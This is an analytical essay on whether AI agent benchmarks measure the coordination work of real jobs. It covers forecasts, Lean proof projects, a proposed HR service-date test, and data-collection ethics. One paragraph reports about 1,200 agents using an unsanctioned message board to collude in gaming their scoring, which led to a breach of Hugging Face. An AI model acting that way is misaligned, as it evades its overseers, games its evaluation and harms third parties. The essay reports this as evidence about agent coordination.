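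A test in which the agent works alone can mismeasure both the error rate and the repair rate. It omits the steps that involve other people, so the measured accuracy will be too high if those steps are harder for agents. In the table, five such steps reduce the success rate without repair from 55% to 36%.

The measured repair rate could be too high or too low. Software often produces an error message when something fails, which helps an agent find its mistake. A wrong service date produces no message and may go unnoticed until the employee complains, so the repair rate in a coding test may be too high for HR work. But an agent in an office can ask the consultant, and a colleague may notice an error before it reaches payroll. A test that excludes both possibilities would underestimate how often errors get repaired. If nothing goes wrong in the test, it provides no information about repair.

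If a colleague catches most of the errors, 89% is the success rate of the agent and the colleague together, and the agent is not working autonomously. According to METR's note on time horizons, a more capable agent may need help half as often but fail in more complex ways, so each intervention takes longer. Five 12-minute interventions take the same hour as ten six-minute ones.

### How forecasters allow for the gap

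Some forecasters explicitly allow for the difference between benchmarks and real work. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, from a project known for its scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". Such a system can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's two methods extends METR's time-horizon trend. The other, "benchmarks-and-gaps", predicts when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, and then adds the time needed to get from there to real-world tasks.

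The forecast usefully estimates the gap separately, so critics can dispute that number without rejecting the rest. But its definition of a superhuman coder covers only the coding part of an engineer's job. A system could meet that definition and still need someone else to settle an argument about what to build.

The AI Futures Project's revised *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three years later than the original model. Its results depend heavily on how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes. METR notes that changing this one assumption can move the date from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to choose between the values. A year's delay from a level error would be small compared with that uncertainty.

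The AI Futures Project also describes an approach that divides AI research and development into many tasks. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE estimate how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) developers will need to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. Such a model could include coordination as tasks that AI automates late. But a list of tasks, like O\*NET, does not by itself show which tasks depend on someone else's decision.

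In 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own email, although most messages take much less time than that. It gave three main reasons: horizons vary greatly between kinds of work, they shrink when a job requires high reliability, and real tasks come with context that is hard to separate from them.

Its examples came from the author's inbox. To answer an email about a possible job, an AI would have to know whether the recipient wanted the job and when they were free to talk. To reply to a follow-up message, it would have to know what the two people had said in an earlier conversation. Access to a calendar would solve part of the problem, but supplying the conversations might mean recording much of people's working lives, which would create privacy and security problems.

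Epoch AI showed how much the choice of tasks matters by citing an argument that a time horizon based on chess would have reached hours or days in the early 1990s. It could not measure how much each of its three reasons contributed. It concluded that readers should pay more attention to how quickly horizons double than to their current length. This treats the omission of coordination work as mainly distorting the length of horizons rather than their growth rate, which is reasonable if different kinds of work improve at similar rates.

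### What workers' ratings can predict

A newer forecast uses a much wider range of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 survey ratings of answers by 41 language models to examples of more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks. Raters with experience of the work scored each answer from one to nine according to how a manager would see it, with seven or more meaning that it was usable without edits.

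The models met that standard in 60% of cases, matched the quality of an average worker in about 50%, and exceeded it in 27%. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' share of usable answers rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If this trend continues, they will produce usable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

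Mertens and colleagues found that success fell much less steeply with task length than it did in METR's data. Doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points. The time horizon doubled every 2.7 months, so a year of progress meant more than four doublings but added only eight to ten points to the success rate. They therefore prefer success rates to horizons as a measure of progress.

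The slope of the curve also affects how serious a level error looks. With such a flat curve, an eightfold shorter horizon would lower success by only about six percentage points, compared with much more on METR's steeper curve. A forecaster who knows only that one horizon is eight times shorter than another therefore can't tell how many more failures to expect.

The survey's main limitation for predicting autonomy is that every prompt had to contain all the relevant information. This excluded tasks that depend on repeated exchanges with other people and can't fit into a single description. Raters removed examples they considered unrealistic, which helps, but an example can be realistic and still leave out how the worker obtained the information. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that supplying this information in a real company may be difficult or costly. Their 2030 forecast therefore covers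 how well models will do text-based tasks that someone has already set up.

### Reasons benchmarks may understate agents

The same restrictions can make agents look worse than they would be at work. The models in the survey could not open files or ask questions, and had to answer in at most 700 words. The word limit probably mattered little for most tasks, since 84% of the answers were under 600 words, but some jobs require a longer document. An agent with tools and a chance to revise might have done better.

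Agents in most tests also start without any memory of the workplace. METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers showed how much this can hold people back. An agent that kept notes from earlier jobs might avoid some of that disadvantage. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users already use skills, which supply context in reusable form. A benchmark that starts every task without such context would not measure its benefit.

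Being able to ask a question can matter just as much. An agent that guesses wrong about unpaid leave in a service-date test might have gotten the answer with one message in a real office.

Forecasts should compare agents with real employees rather than with a 100% success rate, because employees also make mistakes, such as choosing the wrong rule or forgetting to tell payroll. Epoch AI points out that the people METR paid succeeded at only about half of the hour-long tasks. That figure understates what motivated employees can do, because many of the failures had causes that don't apply to AI, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded giving up early.

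An agent can also be valuable long before it is reliable enough to work alone. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and people may overrate tools they enjoy using. Still, the respondents were colleagues of the researchers whose agents failed at about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day, so they could presumably tolerate some failures.

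The main reason to expect a forecast to be too slow is that AI now helps develop AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

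The estimate is uncertain. METR's main measure, an index of benchmark scores, gives a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, but other ways of analyzing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers reduces the 1.9 figure to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Even so, the finding exceeded some well-informed forecasters' expectations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Recent forecasts that ignored coordination have therefore sometimes predicted progress that was too slow, because they underestimated technical progress by more than any error from the omission.

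Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That is evidence against the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, at least for AI research. But an AI company can reorganize its own research more freely than a hospital or a bank can change who may approve a treatment or a loan.

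If the faster progress extends to coordination-heavy work, it will shorten the delay from a level error. With horizons doubling every two months instead of four, agents would close an eightfold gap in six months instead of a year. If only well-specified tasks speed up, the gap will widen from eightfold to 64-fold within a year. Most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it can't show which is happening.

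## Could agents or reorganized work make this coordination unnecessary?

If agents are slow to learn coordination, firms could try to reduce the need for it. Much coordination exists because people have limited attention, memory and speed. Teams hold meetings because nobody can read everything their colleagues write, and hospital staff brief the next shift because they have to go home. Agents could share one complete record, read all of it and work through the night. If firms redesigned jobs around such agents, the coordination that benchmarks omit might soon matter much less.

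In the service-date case, the HR employee spent most of the week asking and waiting. Suppose the two companies had put a rule on unpaid leave in the merger agreement, moved both sets of payroll records into one system, and named a person to decide exceptions. An agent with no skill at dealing with people could then have set most of the dates in minutes, because it would rarely have needed to consult anyone.

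Barres and colleagues partly concede this. They take their six dimensions from theories about people who have limited reasoning ability, specialized knowledge and interests of their own, and they accept that a workforce of agents might change those assumptions. They also cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attempt to game their scoring. The attempt led to a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents can evidently coordinate in large numbers, though here they did so against the wishes of the people responsible for them.

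### How dozens of agents divided up a proof

The best evidence for the objection comes from two mathematics projects in 2026. In both, agents translated an existing proof into Lean, a programming language that checks every logical step. One proof was of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had expected the translation to take years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents finished it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean.

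Their early attempts made some progress but failed because the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped coordinating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. Tianyi Peng, who leads that group, also works at Anthropic and started the Fermat project.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where each theorem statement is a separate task that nobody can edit after an agent posts it. An agent facing a hard theorem can submit a proof that relies on several easier statements, even if nobody has proved those yet. If theorem A follows from B, C and D, one agent can show that it does while three others work on B, C and D without reading each other's proofs. Once all three are done, the platform marks A as proved. A shared graph shows which statements are still open,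 and agents can search descriptions of finished ones to reuse them.

This arrangement replaces much of the conversation between agents. If 40 agents had to keep each other informed directly, 780 pairs would have to share updates (40 × 39 ÷ 2), whereas with a shared graph each agent has to consult only one record. The fixed statements also prevent the kind of clash that halved the success rate in CooperBench, where two agents changed the same program without seeing each other's code.

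The agents still made mistakes and disagreed. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run, describes how one agent approved a false lemma on the last day and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Two days earlier, agents found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and proved everything in that branch by 12:54 p.m.

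Here a counterexample or a proof that Lean accepted was enough to settle a dispute, and nobody had to placate the agent that was wrong. In an office, the outcome might depend on who is more senior or more persuasive.

Poor planning also did the agents little harm. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish one major part of the proof, and they finished it that evening. An agent waiting on an unfinished part could work on another open statement. But in the service-date case, payroll closes on Friday even if the estimates were wrong.

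### What was left for people to do

During the run, people did very little. They wrote the one-line statement of the goal, but no other mathematics or Lean, and occasionally suggested priorities. For instance, Peng told the agents that one construction "sounds high priority".

People had done far more beforehand. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, other mathematicians wrote the simplified version that the agents followed, and the agents adapted 106 files from two earlier human-led projects. Their source material was therefore well understood and unlikely to change during the 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, said the result adds nothing to our understanding of mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

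A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. Their platform therefore requires a person to approve a project's final goal, definitions and main intermediate results before agents start work.

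Fermat's Last Theorem was unusually easy in this respect. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained the theorem's statement, so a program could confirm that the agents had proved exactly that, and a badly chosen definition partway through the proof could not have weakened the result. Few office goals can be stated in one line that everyone has already accepted.

People were more involved in the other project, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project's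 website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), lists 31 human contributors and includes the blueprint they gave the agents at the start. The work was split into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

The published proof was less reliable than Fermat's. 虎嗅网 reports that the system found 34 major errors, including a false claim in a 1986 proof of a result that the classification needs. The repair required a new theorem based on earlier work by Ronald Solomon, and the team worked on it with him and another specialist, Richard Lyons. Lean could reject the faulty argument but could not supply a better one or identify who might help.

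A separate team has formalized four theorems on the way to the same classification. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the team ran independent tasks in parallel but made changes one at a time if they might affect the whole project. This was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks. When the system met something doubtful, it stopped and passed the question to a person. So even with a reliable checker, the project still needed to make some changes in sequence and leave some decisions to people.

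### The costs that came later

The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem avoided some coordination by duplicating work. According to Claude's own assessment of the finished proof, included in Anthropic's log, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. People who maintain a shared library would normally agree on one version and put it where everyone could find it.

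Duplication also makes later changes harder. Moving the proof to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib meant changing 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repair. The extra work matters little for a proof that only has to be right once, but a payroll system has to keep working as tax rules change.

Schmidt and Bannon's argument that coordination tools need articulation work of their own also applies here. They called such tools "local and temporary closures", a phrase quoted in the 1992 newsletter. Prove2Me fits that description because somebody had to design its rules, and on other Prove2Me projects a person has to choose the main intermediate results so that agents don't formalize the same lemma in incompatible ways.

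But one set of rules covered about 30,000 theorems, and agents did most of the remaining coordination themselves. Schmidt and Bannon are probably right that firms can't abolish articulation work, though people may not have to be the ones who do it.

### Do teams of agents have the problems of organizations?

A related reply is that firms would only replace one organization with another. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, Arrieta, He and colleagues (2026) argue that any group pursuing a goal faces the same basic problems, whether its members are people or machines. They found that the failures in an existing classification, based on 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, matched the problems of human organizations almost perfectly.

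That is a good reason to use organization theory when designing agent teams, but it is weaker evidence that coordination will keep taking a lot of effort. The categories are meant to cover every problem of organizing, so a close fit is not very surprising. The fit also doesn't show how often newer agents fail or how much time it takes to prevent a failure. A problem that all organizations face can still take little effort to solve, as the graph of theorems shows.

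In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) considers the resemblance only partial. Agents don't defend their status or form friendships, and a firm can copy or reset them with few social consequences. But they lose information when they hand work over, and several agents may make the same mistake and then agree with each other. Liu compared seven ways of organizing agents on 8,000 simulated tasks and examined runs with real models. Agents organized like human teams often did worse when this added handovers and checking, while agents with a shared record tended to do better. Liu presents these results as evidence about causes, not as an estimate of how agent teams perform in general.

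Some of the ways people organize work may still be useful. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a design in which critic agents review work at several stages. The reviews take longer but catch more errors, and companies have approval chains for the same reason. In simpler designs, a lead agent combines the others' results and can miss conflicts between decisions it never saw.

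Better models may make such arrangements less necessary, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. Anthropic credits Prove2Me with rescuing the Fermat project, but it reports no controlled comparison of the same model with and without the platform, which Peng helped design. Chen and colleagues describe smaller projects in which three to nine agents formalized a research paper or a textbook in one to just over two weeks. They acknowledge they can't separate the effect of stronger models from that of the platform. If stronger models explain most of the success, it should spread to other kinds of work, including office work, as models improve, but if the platform explains most of it, it will spread only where someone can divide the work as cleanly.

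### What earlier software removed

Firms were trying to automate coordination long before they had agents. The print shop's workflow system mostly added work, but *Workflow Systems* (Grinter, 2000) found that similar software helped programmers at two companies in the mid-1990s. The software recorded every version of every file, who was changing the file and what state it was in.

The software was most successful at "the build", in which someone assembles everyone's latest code into a working product. In teams without it, a build manager asked each programmer which files had changed and what the changes were supposed to fix. Near a release, this could happen two or three times a day. In teams with the software, programmers marked their files as finished, and the software collected and compiled them. It also kept related changes together so a build didn't include half of a repair. Build managers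 who had worked both ways all preferred the software.

Build managers who made the visits knew more than their colleagues about the state of the whole product, a benefit the software didn't replace. But the software showed every programmer who was working on what. One programmer saw that a colleague already had a file open and emailed to ask for a small change, so they didn't have to merge two versions later.

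The software often failed at merging. If two programmers had changed different parts of a file, it could show the versions side by side and let one of them choose. If both had changed the same lines, the person merging them needed to know what each programmer had been trying to do and why. The software couldn't show that, but it did show the other programmer's name, and the two worked out a new design together.

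A rule about assigning work caused another failure. The software let programmers change code only to fix a problem assigned to them. A group met to assign problems, but it couldn't meet often enough, so programmers ran out of work they were allowed to do. Managers solved this by letting programmers create and assign their own problems. Many programmers then started using the system to plan their days.

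Grinter gives four reasons for the successes. The programmers accepted the software's model of their work, its displays were useful to them, it automated tasks people were glad to lose, and their managers let them change how they used it. The print shop's contract prevented such changes. Grinter's cases were also favorable, since one of the two companies made the software and its programmers were designing a tool for themselves.

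This history makes it hard to predict which work will stay with people. Barres and colleagues cite a book by Garicano, Li and Wu whose title, *Messy Jobs: The Work That AI Cannot Reach* (2026), suggests a lasting boundary. But going from desk to desk to find out which files were ready would once have looked like work for a person, and software that couldn't hold a conversation took it over. Programmers only had to mark their files in a standard way. Current agents might also handle many of the difficult merges if the programmers' reasons are written down somewhere.

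### Where could firms design coordination away?

Three conditions made these successes possible. Everyone accepted a reliable check on the work, so people or agents didn't have to persuade each other that it was right. The inputs were stable enough for someone to divide the work only once. And few outsiders had a say, so the people in charge could change rules that didn't work.

Coordinating with outsiders remains a problem even if they have agents too. *Relic* (2026) notes that two organizations' agents may be able to exchange messages without having settled who owns a task, what counts as evidence that it is done, or how to resolve a dispute. Someone has to negotiate those terms. In the service-date case, a program could check the arithmetic, but an employee whose pension depends on the result might reject the rule itself, and no program can decide whether the rule is fair.

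Nobody seems to have counted how many jobs meet all three conditions. Computing and mathematical occupations, where automatic checks are most common, employ only a small share of American workers. Even there, the checks are often incomplete, since maintainers rejected half of the AI-written solutions that had passed their projects' tests. So probably only a small minority of whole jobs meet the conditions, though it is much more common for parts of jobs to meet them, such as matching payments to invoices, compiling software or reconciling stock records.

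Firms can also create the conditions. The merging companies, for example, could have agreed on a rule in advance. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the work recurs. If lawyers and managers need 40 hours to agree on a rule for unpaid leave, and the rule saves two hours per employee, it saves time overall once it covers more than 20 employees. A merger that affects 300 people would justify the effort, but a dispute about one person's unusual career probably would not.

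## How could an evaluation measure coordination work?

Firms can't eliminate all coordination through standardization, so they need to know how well an agent handles the rest. Barres and colleagues suggest keeping the technical task roughly the same while varying the organizational conditions. The service-date task suits this approach because the calculation takes seconds. If an agent gets the date right when it has all the facts but wrong when it has to ask for them, the arithmetic didn't cause the error.

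### One task in four versions

The employee in this example joined the acquired company on March 3, 2014, took six months of unpaid leave, and transferred to the new employer on July 1, 2026. The correct service date is September 3, 2014, in every version below.

| Version | What the agent faces | What its mistakes suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Facts supplied | The folder contains the personnel file, the handbook, the merger clause, the consultant's note that unpaid leave doesn't count, and the clerk's note that this person's "sick leave" was unpaid. The agent may set the date itself. | It misread a document or miscalculated. |
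| Facts spread among colleagues | The folder contains only the personnel file and the handbook. A lawyer, the consultant and the clerk have the other facts and give them when asked. | July 1, 2026 suggests it relied on the handbook. March 3, 2014 suggests it never learned about the leave. |
| Slow approval | The folder is complete, but the HR director must approve the date. The director takes two days to reply, and payroll closes on Friday. | A correct date that arrives late suggests it asked too late. |
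| Policy change | The folder is complete, except that the policy at first counts unpaid leave as service. Halfway through, the director announces that it no longer does. | March 3, 2014 suggests it missed the announcement. |

The test can run on a simulated clock, so a two-day wait costs the researchers nothing.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of cases when it is given the facts, 65% when the facts are spread among colleagues, 80% when approval is slow and 70% when a policy changes. The three conditions lower its success rate by 25, 10 and 20 percentage points. If each version used cases from a different set of 100 employees, each difference would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true effect of slow approval might be close to zero. Using the same 100 employees in every version would probably narrow the margins.

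Real cases often combine these conditions. If each one reduced success by the same proportion as it does alone, a version with all three would have a success rate of about 45%:

0.90 × (65 ÷ 90) × (80 ÷ 90) × (70 ÷ 90) ≈ 0.45

A much lower result would suggest that the conditions make each other harder. For example, if the policy changes while the agent is waiting for approval, it has to find out whether the director approved the date under the old rule or the new one.

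Spreading the facts among colleagues also makes the task longer, which might lower success by itself. To check, a designer could put the same facts back in the folder but bury them among irrelevant files. If success fell to 80% in that version, about 15 of the 25 points would come from dealing with colleagues and the other 10 from searching.

HR staff should attempt the same versions of the task. If their success rate also fell, say by 20 points, when they had to ask colleagues, the agent's 25-point drop would mostly reflect the difficulty of the task.

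Some tests already make this kind of comparison for a single condition. τ²-bench (Barres et al.) compares an agent working alone with one that has to guide a customer, and CooperBench compares one programmer with two.

### What to score besides the date

An agent can find the right date and still handle the case badly. Barres and colleagues therefore separate the quality of the answer from how well the agent dealt with other people's work, whether it respected the organization's rules, and how much time and money it used. They also recommend considering delays and extra work for others. In the service-date test, a designer could record:

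| Measure | What to record | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Whether each question went to someone who had a needed fact or could name someone who did | It asks the consultant something that the handbook answers |
| Authority | Whether approval came before the action that required it | It sends the date to payroll without waiting for the director |
| Confidentiality | What the agent opened, and what it told to whom | It quotes the merger clause to the employee |
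| Time taken | When the agent asked, and when it finished | It asks for approval on Thursday |
| Other people's time | How long colleagues spent reading and answering | It writes to the whole department |

Designers should report rule-breaking separately from accuracy, not average the two. If an agent gets 80 of 100 dates right but breaks a confidentiality or approval rule in 12 of those 80 cases, an employer can accept only 68. Barres and colleagues mention a nurse giving a routine dose of medication. A physician must order the dose and a pharmacist must check it, so giving the correct dose before the pharmacist's check would still be a serious failure.

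The number of questions an agent asks is harder to interpret. An agent that asks none may be guessing, but someone looking for the former payroll clerk may reasonably ask two people who turn out not to know. Because the designer of a simulation decides who knows what, a program can check which questions could have helped. To judge how many unsuccessful questions are reasonable, though, the designer would need to see how many such questions HR staff ask.

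Time taken from others can change the result substantially. Suppose an HR employee normally spends 180 minutes on a case and takes 30 minutes from colleagues. With an agent, the employee spends only 25 minutes briefing and checking it, but the agent writes to 40 people, who spend an average of four minutes each on the message. The employee saves 155 minutes, while the company saves only 25:

(180 + 30) − (25 + 160) = 25

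Wang and colleagues, who mapped benchmarks to the labor market, also want scores for each stage of a task. They found that agents had trouble getting information and coordinating with others even on relatively simple tasks, which a single overall score would hide. Writing checkpoints by hand takes a lot of work, so they suggest recording people doing the task and using software to derive the checkpoints from the recordings. In the service-date task, the checkpoints might include getting permission to read the clause and contacting the clerk.

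Checkpoints would make detailed scoring easier, but they could also penalize an agent for getting the same information another way. If the benefits administrator has a letter confirming the unpaid leave, the agent doesn't need to ask the clerk. A checkpoint should therefore require the agent to obtain the fact, regardless of who supplies it.

### What does the next person need?

The HR employee still has work to do once the date is right, because payroll needs to know that the director approved it and the benefits administrator may have to explain the rule to the person affected. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-page record that makes such requirements explicit. The record states what work a benchmark represents, the conditions of the test, what the work must leave for the next person or system, and which parts of that the score covers.

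The instructions or the benchmark's claims may require something that the score doesn't check. Hua and colleagues call this an evaluation gap. The designer should then add a check or claim less. If a requirement comes only from how people usually do such work, they call the missing check a scope boundary, and the score remains valid for what the benchmark claims to measure.

Hua and colleagues audited APEX-SWE, a software benchmark from Mercor, and found that its tests can pass seriously faulty work. One task is to upload a list of users to a storage service. They wrote three faulty scripts for it, including one that uploaded only the first row and another that scrambled every email address. All three passed the benchmark's six tests, but adding one check caught them all. In another task, a script that never queried the ticketing system and uploaded an empty table passed all 14 tests.

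The researchers concluded that 13 of the 25 public tasks they audited would accept altered data. They ran faulty scripts for only two tasks and judged the rest by reading the test code. Two of the researchers initially agreed on how to classify 21 of the 25 tasks. The exact count is therefore less certain than the two demonstrations. If test designers can overlook an empty table, they can probably also overlook a missing approval.

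The record makes a benchmark's limits clear, but designers can meet its requirements by claiming less. Under Hua and colleagues' rule, GDPval doesn't need to test whether anyone signs off on a document, because its designers never claimed it did. Hua and colleagues also treat coordination as one of 18 kinds of work, covering 603 (about 5%) of the 12,464 O\*NET task statements they classified. The service-date task would fall outside that category if its designer labeled it record-keeping. The designer could still include the coordination in the test conditions by stating who holds each fact and who must approve the result.

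### Simulations, real people and working teams

Researchers could run the four versions with simulated or real colleagues. They could also try agents in working teams, or watch people at work to decide what to test.

| Approach | Realism | Repeatability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled variation with simulated colleagues | Limited, because models are poor substitutes for people in some respects | High | Low per run once the designer has built the test |
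| Real people playing the colleagues | Higher, because they misunderstand and forget, but they have little at stake | Moderate, because people answer differently | High for every new model |
| Trials in working teams | Highest, because relationships and consequences are real | Low, because teams and their work change | Very high, and mistakes affect real work |
| Ethnographic observation | High for people's work, but it doesn't test an agent | Low, though many tests can use the findings | Weeks of a researcher's time in each workplace |

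If people playing colleagues spent 30 minutes on each case, running 100 cases in each of the three harder versions would take 150 hours per model. Researchers could use simulated colleagues for most comparisons and repeat a fifth of the cases with people in 30 hours. That sample would be too small to measure each version precisely, but it could reveal a large error in the simulation.

Neither arrangement shows what happens after colleagues have worked with an agent for months. According to Qadri and colleagues, most earlier experiments with AI "teammates" were short and took place in artificial settings such as video games and flight simulators, often with groups of strangers. In their own study of Team Agent, they followed real teams for months but did not try to measure the agent's performance.

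A company could measure performance by giving the agent to randomly chosen teams first and comparing how long people in both groups spend on coordination. The result would apply most directly to that company. Hua and colleagues point out that workplace studies are good for answering local questions, while public benchmarks let people compare systems before deploying them.

Consent also affects what a trial can show. Every member of a team had to agree before Team Agent joined, and teams could add the tag "#NoAgent" to a message, document or bug report to stop the agent from reading it. These protections are sensible, but teams that agree may be unusually keen on AI, and the conversations they withhold may be the ones that require the most tact.

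Observation can help designers decide how much each condition should count. Suppose researchers follow an HR department for a month and find that facts are spread among colleagues in 60% of cases, approval is slow in 30%, and a policy changes in 5%. If the costs simply add up, the example agent would lose 19 points on average:

(0.60 × 25) + (0.30 × 10) + (0.05 × 20) = 19

Its expected success rate in that department would be 71%. The policy change reduces success more than slow approval does when it happens, but it is so rare that it lowers the expected rate by only one point. Another department might have a very different mix.

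Watching people work could also improve model-generated tasks. Wang and colleagues found that many automatically generated benchmarks contained only simplified fragments of work. They recommend generating tasks from combinations of skills that real jobs require. For instance, a designer who had watched HR staff would know that someone who has to read a contract often also has to persuade a lawyer to release it.

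### What if developers train on the test?

If coordination scores become important, AI developers will try to raise them, and a score can rise without the agent getting better at coordinating.

After enough practice on the service-date test, an agent might learn that a former clerk always has the missing fact, that simulated colleagues reveal everything after two polite questions, or that asking permission for every step never lowers its score. In an office, the same habits would lead it to look for a clerk who doesn't exist and overwhelm the director with requests.

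Designers can make these shortcuts less useful by changing who holds the facts and by including cases in which the agent should act without asking. They can also keep some cases secret. Preferably, these would be whole simulated companies with their own staff and rules, because changing only the names within the same company would leave most of the pattern intact. Designers can also repeat some cases with real people to check whether improvements carry over. If training raised the score by 20 points with simulated colleagues but only five with people, most of the improvement would not have carried over.

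Training for the test can also produce real ability. An agent that practices on thousands of varied cases may learn, as a new employee does, to ask early when a colleague tends to reply slowly. Training for the test is therefore a serious problem for a single public set of cases with predictable colleagues. It is a weaker argument against measuring coordination at all, since developers have less reason to work on a skill that nobody scores.

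### Who else could use the records?

To build realistic tests, designers need to know how people coordinate, and the obvious way to find out is to record them. But these records may harm the people recorded. In the print shop, for example, staff kept work moving by starting jobs before the order arrived. Documenting this practice could help a benchmark designer, but it might also lead a manager to forbid it.

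Lucy Suchman, who had earlier studied the accounting office, discussed this problem in a 1995 article. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Making work visible*, she warned that technologies for coordinating work locally also come to serve "the interests of global control". Airline ground staff track planes so that they can work together, but managers can use the same information to evaluate the staff. Closer tracking could also reduce the freedom staff had to reconcile the official schedule with what it took to get a plane off the ground. Suchman also argued that people gain power when they can describe their own work.

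It matters who describes the work, because records are selective. *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* treats visibility as something people negotiate, and the podcast Talking About Organizations notes that the article includes cases where the worker is visible but the product of the work is not. A keystroke log can have the same effect, since it records that the HR employee typed very little on Tuesday but not that they spent the day persuading a lawyer by telephone.

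In April 2026, Meta announced a tool that would record employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train agents. The company said that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers, and that it would not use the data for anything else (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against the program. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption.

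The promise to limit the use of the data did not resolve concerns about the program. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* that Meta had paused the program after sensitive data was exposed. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the program had been suspended after worker protests and an internal leak that exposed collected information across the company. These reports don't show how many other employers collect such data for training.

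Monitoring to control workers is much more common. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that thousands of employers track their workers' location, productivity or communications. At one clinic, managers monitored how many appointments a pharmacist had and how long each lasted, then told her to see patients more quickly. She often had to bring in interpreters for patients who spoke limited English, and the length of an appointment doesn't show this work. *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes similar software across many kinds of work in California, which recently passed four laws that set initial limits on automation at work.

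Benchmark designers can avoid much of this harm. The four-version test doesn't need recordings of real employees, because HR staff could invent the cases and decide what to include. They might leave out tasks they don't think of as work, like the AI researchers Forsythe studied, so a designer may still need someone to observe them at work. The observer could note that an approval took two days without recording whose approval it was.

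The risk of exposing individual workers' behavior to their employer is hardest to avoid in trials with working teams. To measure how much time an agent takes from others, researchers have to record when colleagues receive its messages and when they answer. A manager could use the same log to identify employees who reply slowly, including those who were slow because they were helping someone else. Researchers could keep the individual records from the employer and report only team totals, but workers would need a say in those terms before recording began.
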